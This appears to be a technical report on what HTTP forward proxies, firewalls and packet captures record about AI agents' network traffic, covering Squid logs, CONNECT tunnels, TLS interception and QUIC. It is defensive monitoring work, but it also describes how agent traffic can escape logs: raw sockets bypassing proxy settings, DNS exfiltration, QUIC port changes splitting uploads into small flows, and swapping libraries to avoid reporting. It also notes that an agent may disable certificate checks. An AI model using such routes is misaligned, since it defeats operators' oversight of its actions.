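# QUIC, WebSockets, SSH and other traffic that HTTP forward proxies record poorly in AI agent logs

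## What an HTTP forward proxy records

An HTTP forward proxy is a server that makes outbound web connections on behalf of other programs, called clients. A client sends its request to the proxy, which contacts the destination and passes the reply back. Companies and schools have long used these proxies to keep copies of popular pages and to filter what their users can reach. Most proxies also keep a log, with about one line per transaction.

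Operators of AI agents now use proxies both to filter traffic and to log it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, calling web services and loading pages. It usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network destinations its commands can reach. Even a tightly confined agent needs some egress (traffic that leaves the sandbox), because the model normally runs on somebody else's servers. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes the production sandboxes at the company V7, where all egress goes through one proxy. Security was the main reason for building it, but simedw also sees a benefit in having a single place to trace what happened.

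The transcript of an agent's commands and its closing summary are a poor basis for an audit. A package installer can start other programs that open their own connections, for example, and the transcript will show only the install command and its output. The summary can be wrong, and an agent that can write to its own log files can change them. A proxy outside the sandbox creates its log from the traffic and stores it where the agent's commands cannot reach it. In *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer at the consultancy INNOQ confines coding agents to a virtual machine and runs the proxy on the host Mac.

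How much such a log contains depends on the form in which the traffic arrives.

### TCP, UDP and TLS

TCP carries a stream of bytes between two programs in order and resends any that are lost. The two ends open a connection before they exchange data and close it afterwards, so a machine in the middle can time the connection and count its bytes. UDP sends individual packets without opening a connection or guaranteeing that they arrive. Programs that need a connection or reliable delivery over UDP have to implement it themselves. Both protocols use port numbers to distinguish services, and 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

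HTTPS is HTTP inside TLS, the encryption layer. In a handshake before any data flows, the client and server agree on keys, and the server presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that a given key belongs to a given hostname. Somebody who watches an HTTPS connection cannot read the requests but can normally read the hostname, because the client's first message names the host in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard way to encrypt that field too, and describes the readable SNI as "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted in TLS 1.3", the current version of the protocol.

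### A plain HTTP request

Web traffic without TLS is easy for a forward proxy to record because the proxy can read the method, URL, headers and body in plain text. *HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) requires a client to send the proxy the complete URL, including the scheme and hostname, whereas a request sent straight to the server would carry only the path. The proxy reads the request, makes the same request to the server and returns the response to the client.

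Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, would log such a request in its native format roughly like this (the line is invented, as are the other sample lines below):

```
1791363600.318    142 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/200 18342 GET http://docs.example.org/guide.html - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.20 text/html
```

Squid's *Customizable Log Formats* explains the ten columns. From left to right, they are the time, the duration in milliseconds, the client's address, Squid's result code with the HTTP status, the bytes delivered to the client, the method, the URL, the user's identity if Squid has one, the route with the server's address, and the content type. `TCP_MISS` means that Squid had no stored copy of the page and fetched it.

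Some of these columns are easy to misread. The timestamp records when Squid writes the line, normally after it has sent the whole reply, so the request began 142 milliseconds earlier. The byte count covers the reply, including its headers, but nothing the client sent, so it doesn't measure data leaving the sandbox. If an agent posts a 50 MB file to a web service and gets a short acknowledgement back, the line shows only a few hundred bytes. Squid has a separate code for the size of the request, but the administrator has to add it to a custom format. The URL can also be incomplete, because the `strip_query_terms` setting removes the query string before Squid writes the line, and many web services take their parameters there.

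When several agents share one address, a hyphen in the eighth column means the log doesn't show which agent made the request. Squid can fill that column with the username from the client's login to the proxy. simedw, who uses a different proxy, puts a short-lived token for each run in the proxy's URL, so every request carries the identity of its run.

### A CONNECT tunnel

Most web traffic is HTTPS, and a client cannot send the proxy a readable request without giving up the encryption between itself and the server. Instead, the client uses the CONNECT method to ask the proxy for a tunnel. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines CONNECT as a request to open a connection to a destination and then relay data in both directions, without interpreting it, until the tunnel closes.

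The client sends `CONNECT api.example.com:443`, which contains only the host and port. The proxy checks the host against its rules, opens a TCP connection to it and answers with status 200. The client's connection to the proxy then works as a TCP tunnel and is no longer an HTTP/1.1 connection (Schwartz, 2026, *Optimistic HTTP Upgrade Security*). The client performs its TLS handshake with the server through the tunnel, and the proxy relays bytes that it cannot read. CONNECT does not require those bytes to be TLS or web traffic.

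```
1791363690.412  90150 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 48210 CONNECT api.example.com:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.10 -
```

The URL column contains only a host and a port, and the content type is missing. The 200 is the proxy's own response to the CONNECT request and means only that the tunnel opened. The line would look the same if the server had answered every request inside the tunnel with an error.

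The log held no record of this tunnel during the 90 seconds it was open. A Squid user asked on the project's mailing list whether Squid could log a tunnel when it opens. Rousskov (2018) replied in *TUNNEL logging* that it could not, because Squid logs a tunnel, like every other transaction, only after it has finished communicating with both sides. An operator who needs to know sooner can attach an external program that Squid notifies of each CONNECT request (Rousskov names three interfaces for this), but this creates a second record to keep. Anyone reading the access log to see what an agent is doing now will therefore miss the connections that are still open.

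Squid can log slightly more about a tunnel without decrypting it. According to Squid's *SslBump Peek and Splice*, an administrator can configure it to "peek" at the start of the handshake, note the SNI, and then "splice" the connection, which means relaying it untouched. The default log format also omits the SNI, which needs its own format code. Squid can also get the server's name by peeking at its certificate, but only on connections that use older TLS versions, because TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate.

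The SNI is most useful when the client never sent a CONNECT request. Network rules can redirect a client's connections to Squid without the client's knowledge, and Squid then creates a CONNECT request from the IP address and port alone. Reading the SNI supplies the missing hostname, unless the client encrypts it using the standard by Rescorla and colleagues. A client that knowingly uses the proxy has to name its destination in the CONNECT request whether or not it encrypts the SNI, so encryption hides less from the proxy when agents have an ordinary proxy configuration.

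Either way, the client supplies the hostname, and it may be false. According to Squid's documentation, most servers refuse a connection meant for another host, but it is trivial to set up a malicious server that accepts the connection and forwards the traffic elsewhere. The address in the ninth column is firmer evidence, because the proxy itself connected to it. No proxy can record what the machine at that address did with the data.

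Peeking also inflates connection counts. According to a reply in *Very basic peek & splice* (2018), another thread on the mailing list, one successful tunnel under a peek-then-splice configuration should produce two CONNECT entries. A script that counts CONNECT lines as connections would therefore count each such tunnel twice.

### TLS interception

To log individual HTTPS requests, the proxy has to decrypt them, so it terminates the client's TLS connection and opens a second one to the server. mitmproxy, the open-source proxy that simedw uses, is built to do this.

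The client sends a CONNECT request as before, and mitmproxy replies that the tunnel is open. The client then starts a TLS handshake intended for the server, but mitmproxy receives it. Once the SNI arrives, mitmproxy pauses the handshake and opens its own TLS connection to the server with the same SNI. Mitmproxy's *About Certificates* describes how it then copies the names from the server's certificate into a new one, signs that with its own CA and presents it to the client. If the client trusts that CA, the handshake completes. The proxy then has the plain text of all traffic between the client and the server, which it encrypts again before forwarding.

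Squid's term for this is "bump". The log then holds a CONNECT line and, after it, a line for each request:

```
1791363600.301     39 10.0.0.5 NONE_NONE/200 0 CONNECT api.example.com:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.10 -
1791363600.498    185 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/200 3902 GET https://api.example.com/v1/tickets/311 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.10 application/json
```

The result tag on the first line varies with Squid's version and configuration. The second line has a full `https://` URL and the server's status code. Unlike with a tunnel, Squid writes the CONNECT line soon after it intercepts the connection and each request line when that request ends, so the record grows while the agent works. The CONNECT line is left over from the set-up and is not an additional request. Jeffries (2015), in *3.5.8 — SSL Bump questions*, told users confused by these lines that the access log records HTTP transactions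 and shows interception only through its side effects in HTTP.

Interception requires every client in the sandbox to trust the proxy's CA. Programming languages and tools keep their lists of trusted CAs in different places, so simedw sets five environment variables to cover them. If one is missing, some program fails with a TLS error, and a coding agent may well respond by switching off certificate checks, a habit that can end up in the code it writes. The developer in INNOQ's post decided against interception because of this certificate work. The proxy there accepts only CONNECT requests to port 443 on a list of 12 permitted entries, so its log never contains a path for the traffic it lets through.

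Some clients also "pin" the certificate they expect and reject the proxy's substitute even where the system trusts the CA. The operator can let such a connection fail or exempt the host from interception, which leaves only a single line in the log for each tunnel. Squid can exempt connections by default, because its *ssl_bump* directive splices any connection that matches no rule, passing it through without decrypting it. Even when a proxy is configured to intercept TLS, a reader of the log still has to check which hosts the interception covered.

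### Levels of record

This report distinguishes three levels of record by how much they contain. A connection-level record gives the destination, times and byte counts of a connection, but not what the client did over it. The tunnel line above is a connection-level record, though it counts bytes in only one direction. A request-level record gives the method, URL and status of each HTTP request, and both plain HTTP and intercepted HTTPS produce it. A content-level record is a stored copy of the messages, commands or queries themselves.

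Squid's access log stops at the second level. The option `log_mime_hdrs` adds the request and reply headers to each line, but not the bodies. mitmproxy passes complete requests and responses to small Python programs that the operator supplies, and such a program could store everything. simedw's program reads responses to track model usage. Operators may not want to keep full copies of an agent's traffic, since it can contain customers' data and passwords.

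### What reaches the proxy, and what happens to the rest

A forward proxy can record only the traffic that reaches it. The usual way to send traffic there is to set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which most web tools respect but programs can ignore. simedw shows a few lines of Python that bypass the proxy by opening a network socket directly and posting data to an outside server. Many ordinary programs also bypass it without any ill intent, because they don't check the variables.

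Because programs can ignore the proxy variables, the network has to enforce use of the proxy. In simedw's sandboxes, the firewall accepts new connections only to the proxy's address and port. It drops all UDP, and it logs and drops TCP connections to anywhere else. In INNOQ's virtual machine, the firewall also drops outbound traffic by default and lets the proxy through, but it allows DNS lookups (the queries that turn hostnames into addresses) on port 53 and anything addressed to the machine's local Docker networks as well.

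From the point of view of the log, any piece of traffic has one of three outcomes.

The traffic may be blocked by the proxy or by the firewall. If the proxy blocks it, the proxy's log has a line for it. In *How to interpret a LOG line?*, Nordstrom (2001) replied to a user who had posted such a line, for a GET request to `http://sms.tiscali.it/`. The line has the usual columns, including the URL, a result of `TCP_DENIED/403` and a size of 898 bytes. `NONE` in the ninth column shows that Squid contacted no server, and the 898 bytes are most likely the error page that Squid sent back. INNOQ's developer uses lines like this to decide which hosts to add to the list of permitted hosts. If the firewall blocks the traffic, the proxy's log has no entry, and the firewall's log may not have one either. In simedw's firewall rules, the rule for stray TCP connections writes a log entry but the rule for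 UDP does not.

It may be allowed and recorded, at one of the levels above.

Traffic may also be allowed but not recorded, as with INNOQ's DNS exception. DNS lookups leave the virtual machine without passing through Squid, and a program can smuggle data out in the hostnames it looks up. The developer knows about this and wants to tighten the rule. Allowed but unrecorded traffic is the outcome that should worry an operator. An operator cannot detect it from the proxy's log alone, because the log is equally empty whether the firewall dropped the traffic, the traffic bypassed the proxy, or the agent did nothing.

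### An invented session

Suppose that an agent at a software company has to fix a bug from a ticket. The session is invented, and so are its numbers. In the course of it the agent does five things on the network:

- **A.** It sends 12 HTTPS requests to the ticket system's API over one TCP connection.
- **B.** It opens a documentation page in a headless browser (a browser without a window), which makes 30 requests over one HTTP/3 connection.
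- **C.** It holds a WebSocket open for 40 minutes and exchanges 1,200 messages over it.
- **D.** It pushes 8 MB of code to a Git server over SSH.
- **E.** It runs three queries over one connection to a PostgreSQL database.

Proxy logs were designed for traffic like Action A. Suppose 10 of its 12 requests read tickets, one posts a comment, and one is a ticket deletion that the server refuses.

Without interception, the tunnel line shown earlier is the whole record: one line, which Squid writes when the connection closes after 90 seconds. It would be the same line if the agent had sent two requests or 50, provided that the replies came to 48,210 bytes. With interception there are 12 request lines, plus the CONNECT line. The last two of them might be these:

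```
1791363671.940    212 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/201 611 POST https://api.example.com/v1/tickets/311/comments - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.10 application/json
1791363688.057     96 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/403 287 DELETE https://api.example.com/v1/tickets/298 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.10 application/json
```

The ticket system returned the 403 on the second line. If the proxy had refused the request, the tag would be `TCP_DENIED`, as in the line from 2001. An operator would want to ask the agent's developers about that DELETE, but the tunnel's single line doesn't show it.

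| Question about action A | Tunnel only | With interception |
|---|---|---|
| Which host did the agent contact? | `api.example.com` | `api.example.com` |
| How many requests did it send? | Unknown | 12 |
| When did it send them? | Within a 90-second span | A time for each |
| Did it try to change or delete anything? | Unknown | One POST, one DELETE |
| Did the server refuse anything? | Unknown | The DELETE, with status 403 |
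| How much did it upload? | Not in the default format | Not in the default format |
| What did the comment contain? | Unknown | Unknown |

The proxy logs a single line partly because the API client reuses its connection. If the client opened a new connection for every request, the proxy would log 12 CONNECT lines even without interception, and a reader could guess the number of requests. The log would still omit the methods, the paths and the refusal.

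## QUIC and HTTP/3: web requests carried over UDP

The 12 ticket requests in action A travelled over TCP, like everything an ordinary forward proxy relays. Action B opens a documentation page in a headless browser, which may instead fetch the page over UDP using HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP. HTTP/3 keeps the methods, URLs and status codes of earlier versions but sends them over QUIC, an encrypted transport protocol that runs over UDP and combines the functions of TCP and TLS. Google started QUIC in 2012, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet standards, published its own version in 2021. QUIC sets up the connection and the encryption in one handshake, so a page can start loading sooner than over TCP.

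### How a client comes to use HTTP/3

An `https://` address doesn't show which versions of HTTP the server supports, so the browser has to find out. It can make an ordinary request over TCP and look for a header like this one in the response:

```
Alt-Svc: h3=":443"; ma=86400
```

`h3` stands for HTTP/3, `:443` is the UDP port on which the server offers it, and `ma` is how many seconds the browser may remember the offer (here, a day). Later requests to that host can use QUIC. The header can also name a different port.

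A server that supports QUIC but doesn't send the header receives little QUIC traffic. *A First Look at QUIC in the Wild* (Rüth, Poese and colleagues, 2018) found about 161,000 domains on QUIC-capable servers in October 2017. Only about 11,000 of them sent the header over HTTPS, and Chrome would not have tried QUIC with the rest.

This way of discovering HTTP/3 makes a proxy's log misleading. The first request goes over TCP, so the log has a line for the host. The browser then switches to UDP and the proxy logs nothing more, so the agent appears to have fetched one page and left the site.

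The other way is an HTTPS record in the DNS, a newer kind of entry that lists the HTTP versions a site's server supports. A browser that looks up this record can open a QUIC connection at once, so the proxy's log may have no line for the host. Or the log may have a stray line for a TCP connection, because browsers often start one as well in case the network drops UDP, and abandon it if QUIC connects first.

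Browsers tend to use HTTP/3 when the server supports it. According to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, a browser and server typically use the highest HTTP version that both support.

### How a QUIC connection opens

*Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* (RFC 9312; Kühlewind and Trammell, 2022) is a guide for people who run networks that carry QUIC. It describes the opening of a connection as four batches of packets.

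The client begins with one or more Initial packets, which contain the ClientHello, the TLS message that normally includes the SNI. The client pads each UDP packet that carries an Initial packet to at least 1,200 bytes, partly to check that the network can carry packets of that size.

The server replies with its own Initial packet, which completes the key exchange, and with Handshake packets, which carry the rest of its side of the handshake, including its certificate, and are protected by the new keys. The client completes its side in the third batch of packets and can send its first requests immediately. The server confirms the handshake in the fourth. A client that has connected to the server before may be able to send encrypted data right after its ClientHello, without waiting for a reply, by using keys from the earlier connection.

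QUIC packets sent during the handshake have a long header, which contains the QUIC version number and two connection IDs. A connection ID is a label that one end chooses and the other end puts on its packets, so the receiver can match them to the right connection. After the handshake, both ends switch to a short header with at most one connection ID and no version number.

### What an observer on the network can read

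An observer here means any device that the packets pass through, such as a firewall or the host machine of a sandbox. It can always read the IP addresses and UDP ports. During the handshake, it can also read the QUIC version and the connection IDs.

It can also read the ClientHello, although Initial packets are encrypted. The IETF's *Using TLS to Secure QUIC*, or RFC 9001, derives the keys for them from the destination connection ID (DCID) in the client's first packet, normally a random value, and from a constant called a salt:

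```
salt           = 0x38762cf7f55934b34d179ae6a4c80cadccbb7f0a
initial_secret = HKDF-Extract(salt, DCID)
client_secret  = HKDF-Expand-Label(initial_secret, "client in", "", 32)
server_secret  = HKDF-Expand-Label(initial_secret, "server in", "", 32)
```

HKDF is a standard way of deriving several keys from one input. A further step turns each side's secret into the keys that encrypt that side's Initial packets. None of the inputs is confidential, since the standard publishes the salt and the packet carries the DCID unencrypted. The encryption is meant to keep equipment from interfering with versions of QUIC that it doesn't know. Each new version should have a new salt, so a device built for version 1 cannot read or alter the Initial packets of a later one.

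To extract the hostname, the observer checks that the packet has a long header, reads the version, confirms that the packet is an Initial, and derives the keys from the DCID. It then removes the header protection. The sender applied this protection by encrypting a 16-byte sample of the packet's ciphertext, taking five bytes of the result as a mask, and combining the mask with the packet number and a few bits of the first byte. The observer can compute the same mask because it has the key. It then decrypts the payload, reassembles the ClientHello from its fragments, and reads the SNI.

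An observer can calculate the Initial keys only if it captures the start of the connection. The keys depend on the connection ID in the client's first packet, even though the client soon switches to one that the server chose.

Kühlewind and Trammell warned in 2022 that a ClientHello can be spread over several packets. This matters more now because many clients have since added a key designed to resist quantum computers. The key takes up more than 1,100 bytes, so the ClientHello no longer fits into one 1,200-byte packet. According to TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), 57.3% of web requests used this kind of key exchange in the third quarter. A monitoring tool that examines only the first packet may therefore fail to find the server name.

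As with TLS over TCP, the name may be false, and Encrypted Client Hello can hide the real one.

The ClientHello usually also lists the application protocols the client supports, and this list is better evidence of HTTP/3 than the port number. Microsoft's file-sharing protocol also uses UDP port 443 when it runs over QUIC, and DNS can run over QUIC too. Kühlewind and Trammell know of no general method for telling QUIC from other unidentified UDP traffic when the handshake is unreadable.

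### What QUIC hides

After the handshake, the observer cannot read requests or responses, just as with TLS over TCP. But QUIC also encrypts most of its transport control information, which makes even a connection-level record harder to produce.

TCP numbers its bytes in the clear, so a device on the path can measure how much data the client sent without counting retransmitted data. QUIC numbers its packets but encrypts those numbers and its acknowledgements, so an observer cannot measure how many packets the network lost. The byte count for a QUIC connection therefore includes retransmitted data and padding that nobody outside the connection can subtract.

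Each HTTP/3 request has its own stream inside the connection. QUIC encrypts the stream numbers, so the observer cannot count requests by counting streams, but could guess the number from bursts of packets.

Devices on the path also can't see when a QUIC connection ends. A TCP connection normally closes with an exchange that any of them can read. In QUIC, the closing message looks like any other encrypted packet, or there is no closing message and both ends let the connection time out. A firewall therefore has to treat the connection as over after a set period without packets. Kühlewind and Trammell recommend at least two minutes for QUIC but report that some networks wait only 30 to 60 seconds. For TCP, the recommended figure is more than two hours. If a monitoring device uses a shorter timer than the client and server do, a pause in the middle of one connection can produce two records.

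### Why a CONNECT tunnel cannot carry QUIC

CONNECT makes the proxy open a TCP connection, but a QUIC server receives its packets over UDP. QUIC packets sent through a CONNECT tunnel to port 443 would reach the server's TCP service, which expects a TLS handshake and would reject them. According to *Proxying UDP in HTTP* (Schinazi, 2022), HTTP had no method for tunnelling UDP before that standard defined one.

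A client with an ordinary proxy configured can therefore either do without HTTP/3 or bypass the proxy. Chrome and Firefox do without HTTP/3, even if the site has offered it. They send a CONNECT request and use HTTP/2 or HTTP/1.1 inside the tunnel. The command-line tool curl also stays on TCP when it uses an HTTP proxy in the normal way.

A proxy setting is a decent defence against unlogged HTTP/3, but only when the client applies it. A script may start a headless browser without passing the setting on. The destination host may be on a list of exceptions, such as the `NO_PROXY` variable, so the client connects to it directly. Or the operator may rely on redirect rules instead of a proxy setting. If those rules cover only TCP ports 80 and 443, they don't match UDP packets, and the browser has no reason to avoid HTTP/3.

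### Which agent tools use HTTP/3

Most of the programs that an agent runs never attempt it.

| Client | HTTP/3 by default? |
|---|---|
| Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari | Yes, if the site offers it and the browser connects directly |
| curl | No; it needs a build with HTTP/3 support and an option such as `--http3` |
| Python's `requests`, `httpx` and `aiohttp` | No; HTTP/3 needs a different library |
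| Node's `https` module and built-in `fetch` | No |

HTTP/3 is therefore mainly a concern for agents that use a browser, though a coding agent can also install a QUIC library and write its own client. The clients in the last three rows can bypass a proxy too, but they do it over TCP, where a TCP redirect rule or firewall can catch them.

TechnologyChecker, a company that surveys the technology behind websites, puts HTTP/3 at 20.17% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, down from 22.98% a year earlier. The figure is provisional and comes from Cloudflare's public traffic data, so it describes the sites that Cloudflare serves. Cloudflare recently revised that data, which raised this year's monthly HTTP/3 figures by about a percentage point but did not reverse the decline. In 2017, soon after Google enabled QUIC for all its users, Rüth and colleagues found that it made up 2.6% to 9.1% of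 traffic, depending on the network.

HTTP/3's share of websites is much higher than its share of requests. W3Techs (2026) found HTTP/3 on 38.6% of all sites in March, and on 88.8% of those behind Cloudflare. These figures include every site that offers HTTP/3, even if no client uses it, so the share of requests is a better measure of network traffic.

Even that share is a poor estimate for agents. TechnologyChecker attributes part of the recent decline to bots, which often run on old HTTP libraries and whose share of requests rose from 30.13% to 35.49% over the same year. The evidence is a correlation between two totals, not a count of the HTTP versions bots used, but it is consistent with the defaults in the table above. It is also consistent with the figures for Singapore, where much of the traffic comes from data centres and HTTP/3 carried only 5.93% of requests. HTTP/3 may carry almost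 no requests from agents that only call APIs, but could carry well over a fifth from agents that browse all day.

### Action B in the logs

Suppose the sandbox in the invented session redirects TCP ports 80 and 443 to Squid and lets UDP out. The headless browser looks up `docs.example.org`, finds an HTTPS record that lists HTTP/3, and opens a QUIC connection. It makes 30 requests over that connection, for the page and its images, scripts, fonts and style sheets.

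Squid's log has no line for any of this: the network allowed the traffic and the proxy didn't record it.

A firewall or host that keeps flow records would have something. A flow record summarises the packets that share a protocol, two addresses and two ports. The record for action B might contain this:

```
09:02:05.320  12.6 s  UDP  10.0.0.5:51544 -> 203.0.113.20:443
   sent        412 packets      61,204 bytes
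   received  1,310 packets   1,604,880 bytes
```

A flow record counts bytes in both directions, unlike a line in Squid's default format, so a large upload would stand out. It doesn't contain a hostname. Rüth and colleagues had the same kind of data from two of their networks and had to treat all traffic on UDP port 443 as QUIC. They noted that this would miss QUIC on other ports and include any other traffic on 443.

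A packet capture adds the hostname if the capturing device saw the first packets and decrypted them.

| Question about action B | Squid's log | Flow record | Packet capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which server did the browser contact? | No entry | `203.0.113.20` | `docs.example.org`, if the SNI is readable |
| Was it HTTP/3? | No entry | Probably, from the port | The client offered `h3` |
| How much data went each way? | No entry | Yes, with repeats and padding | Yes, with repeats and padding |
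| How many requests were there? | No entry | Unknown | Unknown |
| Which pages did it fetch? | No entry | Unknown | Unknown |

If the browser had been configured with the proxy's address, the proxy would have logged one tunnel line for the same page without TLS interception, or a CONNECT line and 30 request lines with it.

### Connection migration

The flow record above corresponds to a single QUIC connection, but one connection can also produce several records. TCP identifies a connection by its two addresses and two ports, so when a phone moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network and its address changes, its TCP connections break. QUIC uses connection IDs instead, so a connection can continue from the new address, which is called connection migration. A device that groups packets by address and port records the migrated connection as two flows that appear unrelated.

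An observer may be able to link the two flows, depending on why the client's address or port changed. Sometimes a NAT, a device that rewrites addresses so that many machines can share one, assigns a client a new port without the client's knowledge. The connection ID may then stay the same, which may let an observer match the flows. A client that moves deliberately has to switch to a new ID, which the server sent it earlier in an encrypted packet, and Kühlewind and Trammell conclude that a passive observer cannot then link the flows by their IDs. QUIC's designers wanted this because a stable ID would let others track a person from one network to the next. Several QUIC connections can also share one pair of addresses and ports, so what looks like one flow may contain more than one connection.

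A browser in a sandbox with one fixed address has little reason to migrate. But a new source port is enough, and any program with a QUIC library can change its port whenever it likes. Selvam and Kulkarni (2026), in *QASM*, tried this against several kinds of network equipment in an emulated network:

- A rate limiter that allowed each connection five packets per second treated every migration as a new connection, so the client could exceed the limit.
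- A NAT opened a new entry for each migration and kept the old ones until they timed out. One client could use up all the available ports and cut off everyone else.
- A load balancer sent the migrated packets to a different server, which ended the connection.

They describe the same problem in Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. Each machine relies on the Linux kernel's table of connections, and repeated migration fills that table.

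A program that uploads a large file over QUIC could change ports every few seconds, leaving an auditor with hundreds of small flow records, none of which would trigger an alert for large transfers. Adding up the bytes by destination address would reveal the upload, because the server's address normally stays the same. However, RFC 9000, QUIC's core specification, lets a server ask the client to move to another server address after the handshake. That request is encrypted, and the flow to the second address has no ClientHello and therefore no SNI.

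Selvam and Kulkarni propose to restore the link by having the client's machine report its connection IDs. A client agent (ordinary software that doesn't use a language model) watches QUIC connections on that machine and reports each new ID to a tracking agent elsewhere on the network. The NAT or rate limiter reads the ID from each packet and uses information from the tracking agent to match it to the original connection. In the reactive mode, the device queries the tracking agent when it encounters an unknown ID, while in the proactive mode the tracking agent sends updates ahead of time.

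In tests, the modified rate limiter held the client to five packets per second, and the modified NAT kept one public address and port for each connection however often it migrated. The NAT took about 5% longer to process packets in reactive mode and under 1% longer in proactive mode. In the latency test, where the client migrated after every tenth packet, the modified NAT was slightly faster than the ordinary one, whose table kept growing. All the modified devices were Python programs on an emulated network, and the paper acknowledges that its performance figures may not apply to real equipment.

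In the earlier guide, Kühlewind and Trammell warn against designs like this NAT's, which keep the public address stable across migrations. Such a NAT hides address changes that the server must detect to protect itself against some attacks. A device that only writes records and doesn't rewrite addresses would avoid this problem.

The larger difficulty for auditing AI agents is that, in the tested version, the reports come from a client agent inside the QUIC library that the client program uses. An AI agent that can install software can use a different library, and the network device treats a connection without a report as a new one. Selvam and Kulkarni also suggest a version that runs in the operating system's kernel and inspects packets just after the library decrypts them. An operator could run this version on the host, out of the AI agent's reach. But a monitor that can read decrypted packets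 could log the HTTP requests directly, which would be far more useful than a list of connection IDs.

### What CONNECT-UDP would add to the log

Schinazi's standard, RFC 9298, defines a method called CONNECT-UDP that lets an HTTP proxy relay QUIC and record that it did so. The client puts the target's host and port into a URL on the proxy, for example `/.well-known/masque/udp/docs.example.org/443/`. The proxy looks up the name, opens a UDP socket to the target and reports success. The client then wraps each UDP packet in a message to the proxy, which unwraps it and sends the contents on unchanged. Replies come back the same way.

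A proxy that supported this and logged in Squid's format might write one line for action B:

```
1791363767.930  42610 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/101 1573440 GET https://proxy.example.org/.well-known/masque/udp/docs.example.org/443/ - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.20 -
```

This is a connection-level record, about as detailed as the line for a CONNECT tunnel. It adds a hostname to what the flow record had, and it has a definite end because the proxy must keep the socket open as long as the client's request lasts and must end the request when it closes the socket. In this example the tunnel outlasts the last packet by 30 seconds because the browser waited that long before giving up the idle connection. The record doesn't show the 30 requests, which only a proxy that decrypted HTTP/3 could list.

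Over HTTP/1.1, the log line shows the method GET and the status 101, so a script that searches for CONNECT lines would miss it. Over HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, the method is CONNECT and a successful status is in the 200s. Unlike TCP, UDP has no connection to open, so the proxy reports success without waiting to hear from the target. The log would show the same status if no server were listening there.

Both the client and the proxy have to support CONNECT-UDP, and a browser with only an ordinary proxy setting will normally use CONNECT over TCP. An operator who enables CONNECT-UDP has to restrict the permitted hosts and ports as carefully as for CONNECT, because the proxy forwards UDP packets whether or not they carry QUIC.

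## Blocking UDP port 443 to force web traffic back to TCP

A common remedy for the gap in action B is a firewall rule that blocks outbound UDP packets to port 443. When the browser's QUIC attempt fails, it retries over TCP, and the network sends that connection to the proxy, which logs it. The rule comes from office networks, where companies inspect staff web traffic for malware and leaks. Zscaler's *Managing the QUIC Protocol* recommends the rule to customers of Zscaler's cloud proxy, and recommends also blocking UDP port 80.

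Blocking UDP port 443 helps most in sandboxes that redirect connections to the proxy without configuring the browser to use it. A browser with the proxy's address in its settings already avoids HTTP/3. For networks that rely on such settings, Broadcom's *Edge SWG support for "QUIC" protocol and "HTTP/3 or H3"*, a guide to one of its proxy appliances, recommends blocking all direct web traffic from clients, over TCP as well as UDP, so that only the proxy can reach the web.

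### Dropping or rejecting the packets

A firewall can drop a packet, which discards it silently, or reject it, which also sends the client an error message over ICMP, the protocol that network devices use to report delivery problems.

When a firewall drops a client's packets, the client cannot tell whether the cause is the firewall, a bad connection or a server that is switched off. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) notes that dropping packets during a QUIC handshake makes the service appear unavailable, for example through a timeout. An agent that encounters such a timeout may well report that the site was down, and only the firewall's log can correct that mistake in the transcript.

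If the firewall rejects QUIC packets instead of silently dropping them, the operating system can pass the error to the client at once, so the client may retry over TCP sooner. Rejecting may also make no difference, because some clients ignore ICMP errors, which an attacker can forge. Vendors differ on whether to reject or drop. Zscaler tells administrators to select "Block/Reset" on its own firewall, "Drop" on one from Palo Alto Networks and "Deny" on Fortinet's FortiGate, while Broadcom tells them to use "reject". Neither Zscaler nor Broadcom gives a reason.

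The block should start with the first packet. In their guide for network operators, Kühlewind and Trammell call it "particularly unwise" to admit a handful of UDP packets and then decide whether to block the rest. If the early packets get through, the client treats QUIC as working on this network, and when the rest are blocked, it has to wait through slow timeouts before it gives up. They also advise against limiting UDP by dropping packets at random. Many handshakes would still succeed, so the browser would stay on a poor QUIC connection and the proxy would never receive the traffic.

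### How browsers fall back

The simplest way to fall back is to try QUIC, wait for a reply, and switch to TCP if none comes. APNIC's *Triggering QUIC* (2025) describes this as the conventional way to introduce a new transport protocol. When QUIC is blocked, the user has to wait for the whole timeout before the page begins to load.

Chrome shortens the wait by starting a QUIC connection, starting a TCP connection 300 milliseconds later, and using whichever is ready first, according to *YouTube over Google's QUIC vs Internet Middleboxes* (Chaudhary, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2022). If a firewall drops the QUIC packets, Chrome uses TCP. Whether the firewall drops or rejects the packets therefore makes little difference to Chrome, but dropping them could delay a client that tries the protocols one after the other by several seconds.

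After the failure, Chrome also marks HTTP/3 at that host and port as broken and uses TCP until the mark expires. The rules are in *broken alternative services* (2017), a source file in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. By default, the mark lasts up to five minutes after the first failure and five minutes after the second, then doubles in length with each further failure, up to a set maximum. A successful HTTP/3 connection clears the mark, and after some kinds of failure, so does a change of network.

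Because of this memory, gaps between blocked attempts in the firewall's log don't mean that the agent stopped browsing. If a browser loads pages from one site continuously for an hour, and each period runs its full length, the log will show attempts at about 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. If the sandbox gives every run a fresh browser profile, the browser starts without the memory, so each run can produce a new blocked attempt for the same site.

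### Clients that do not fall back

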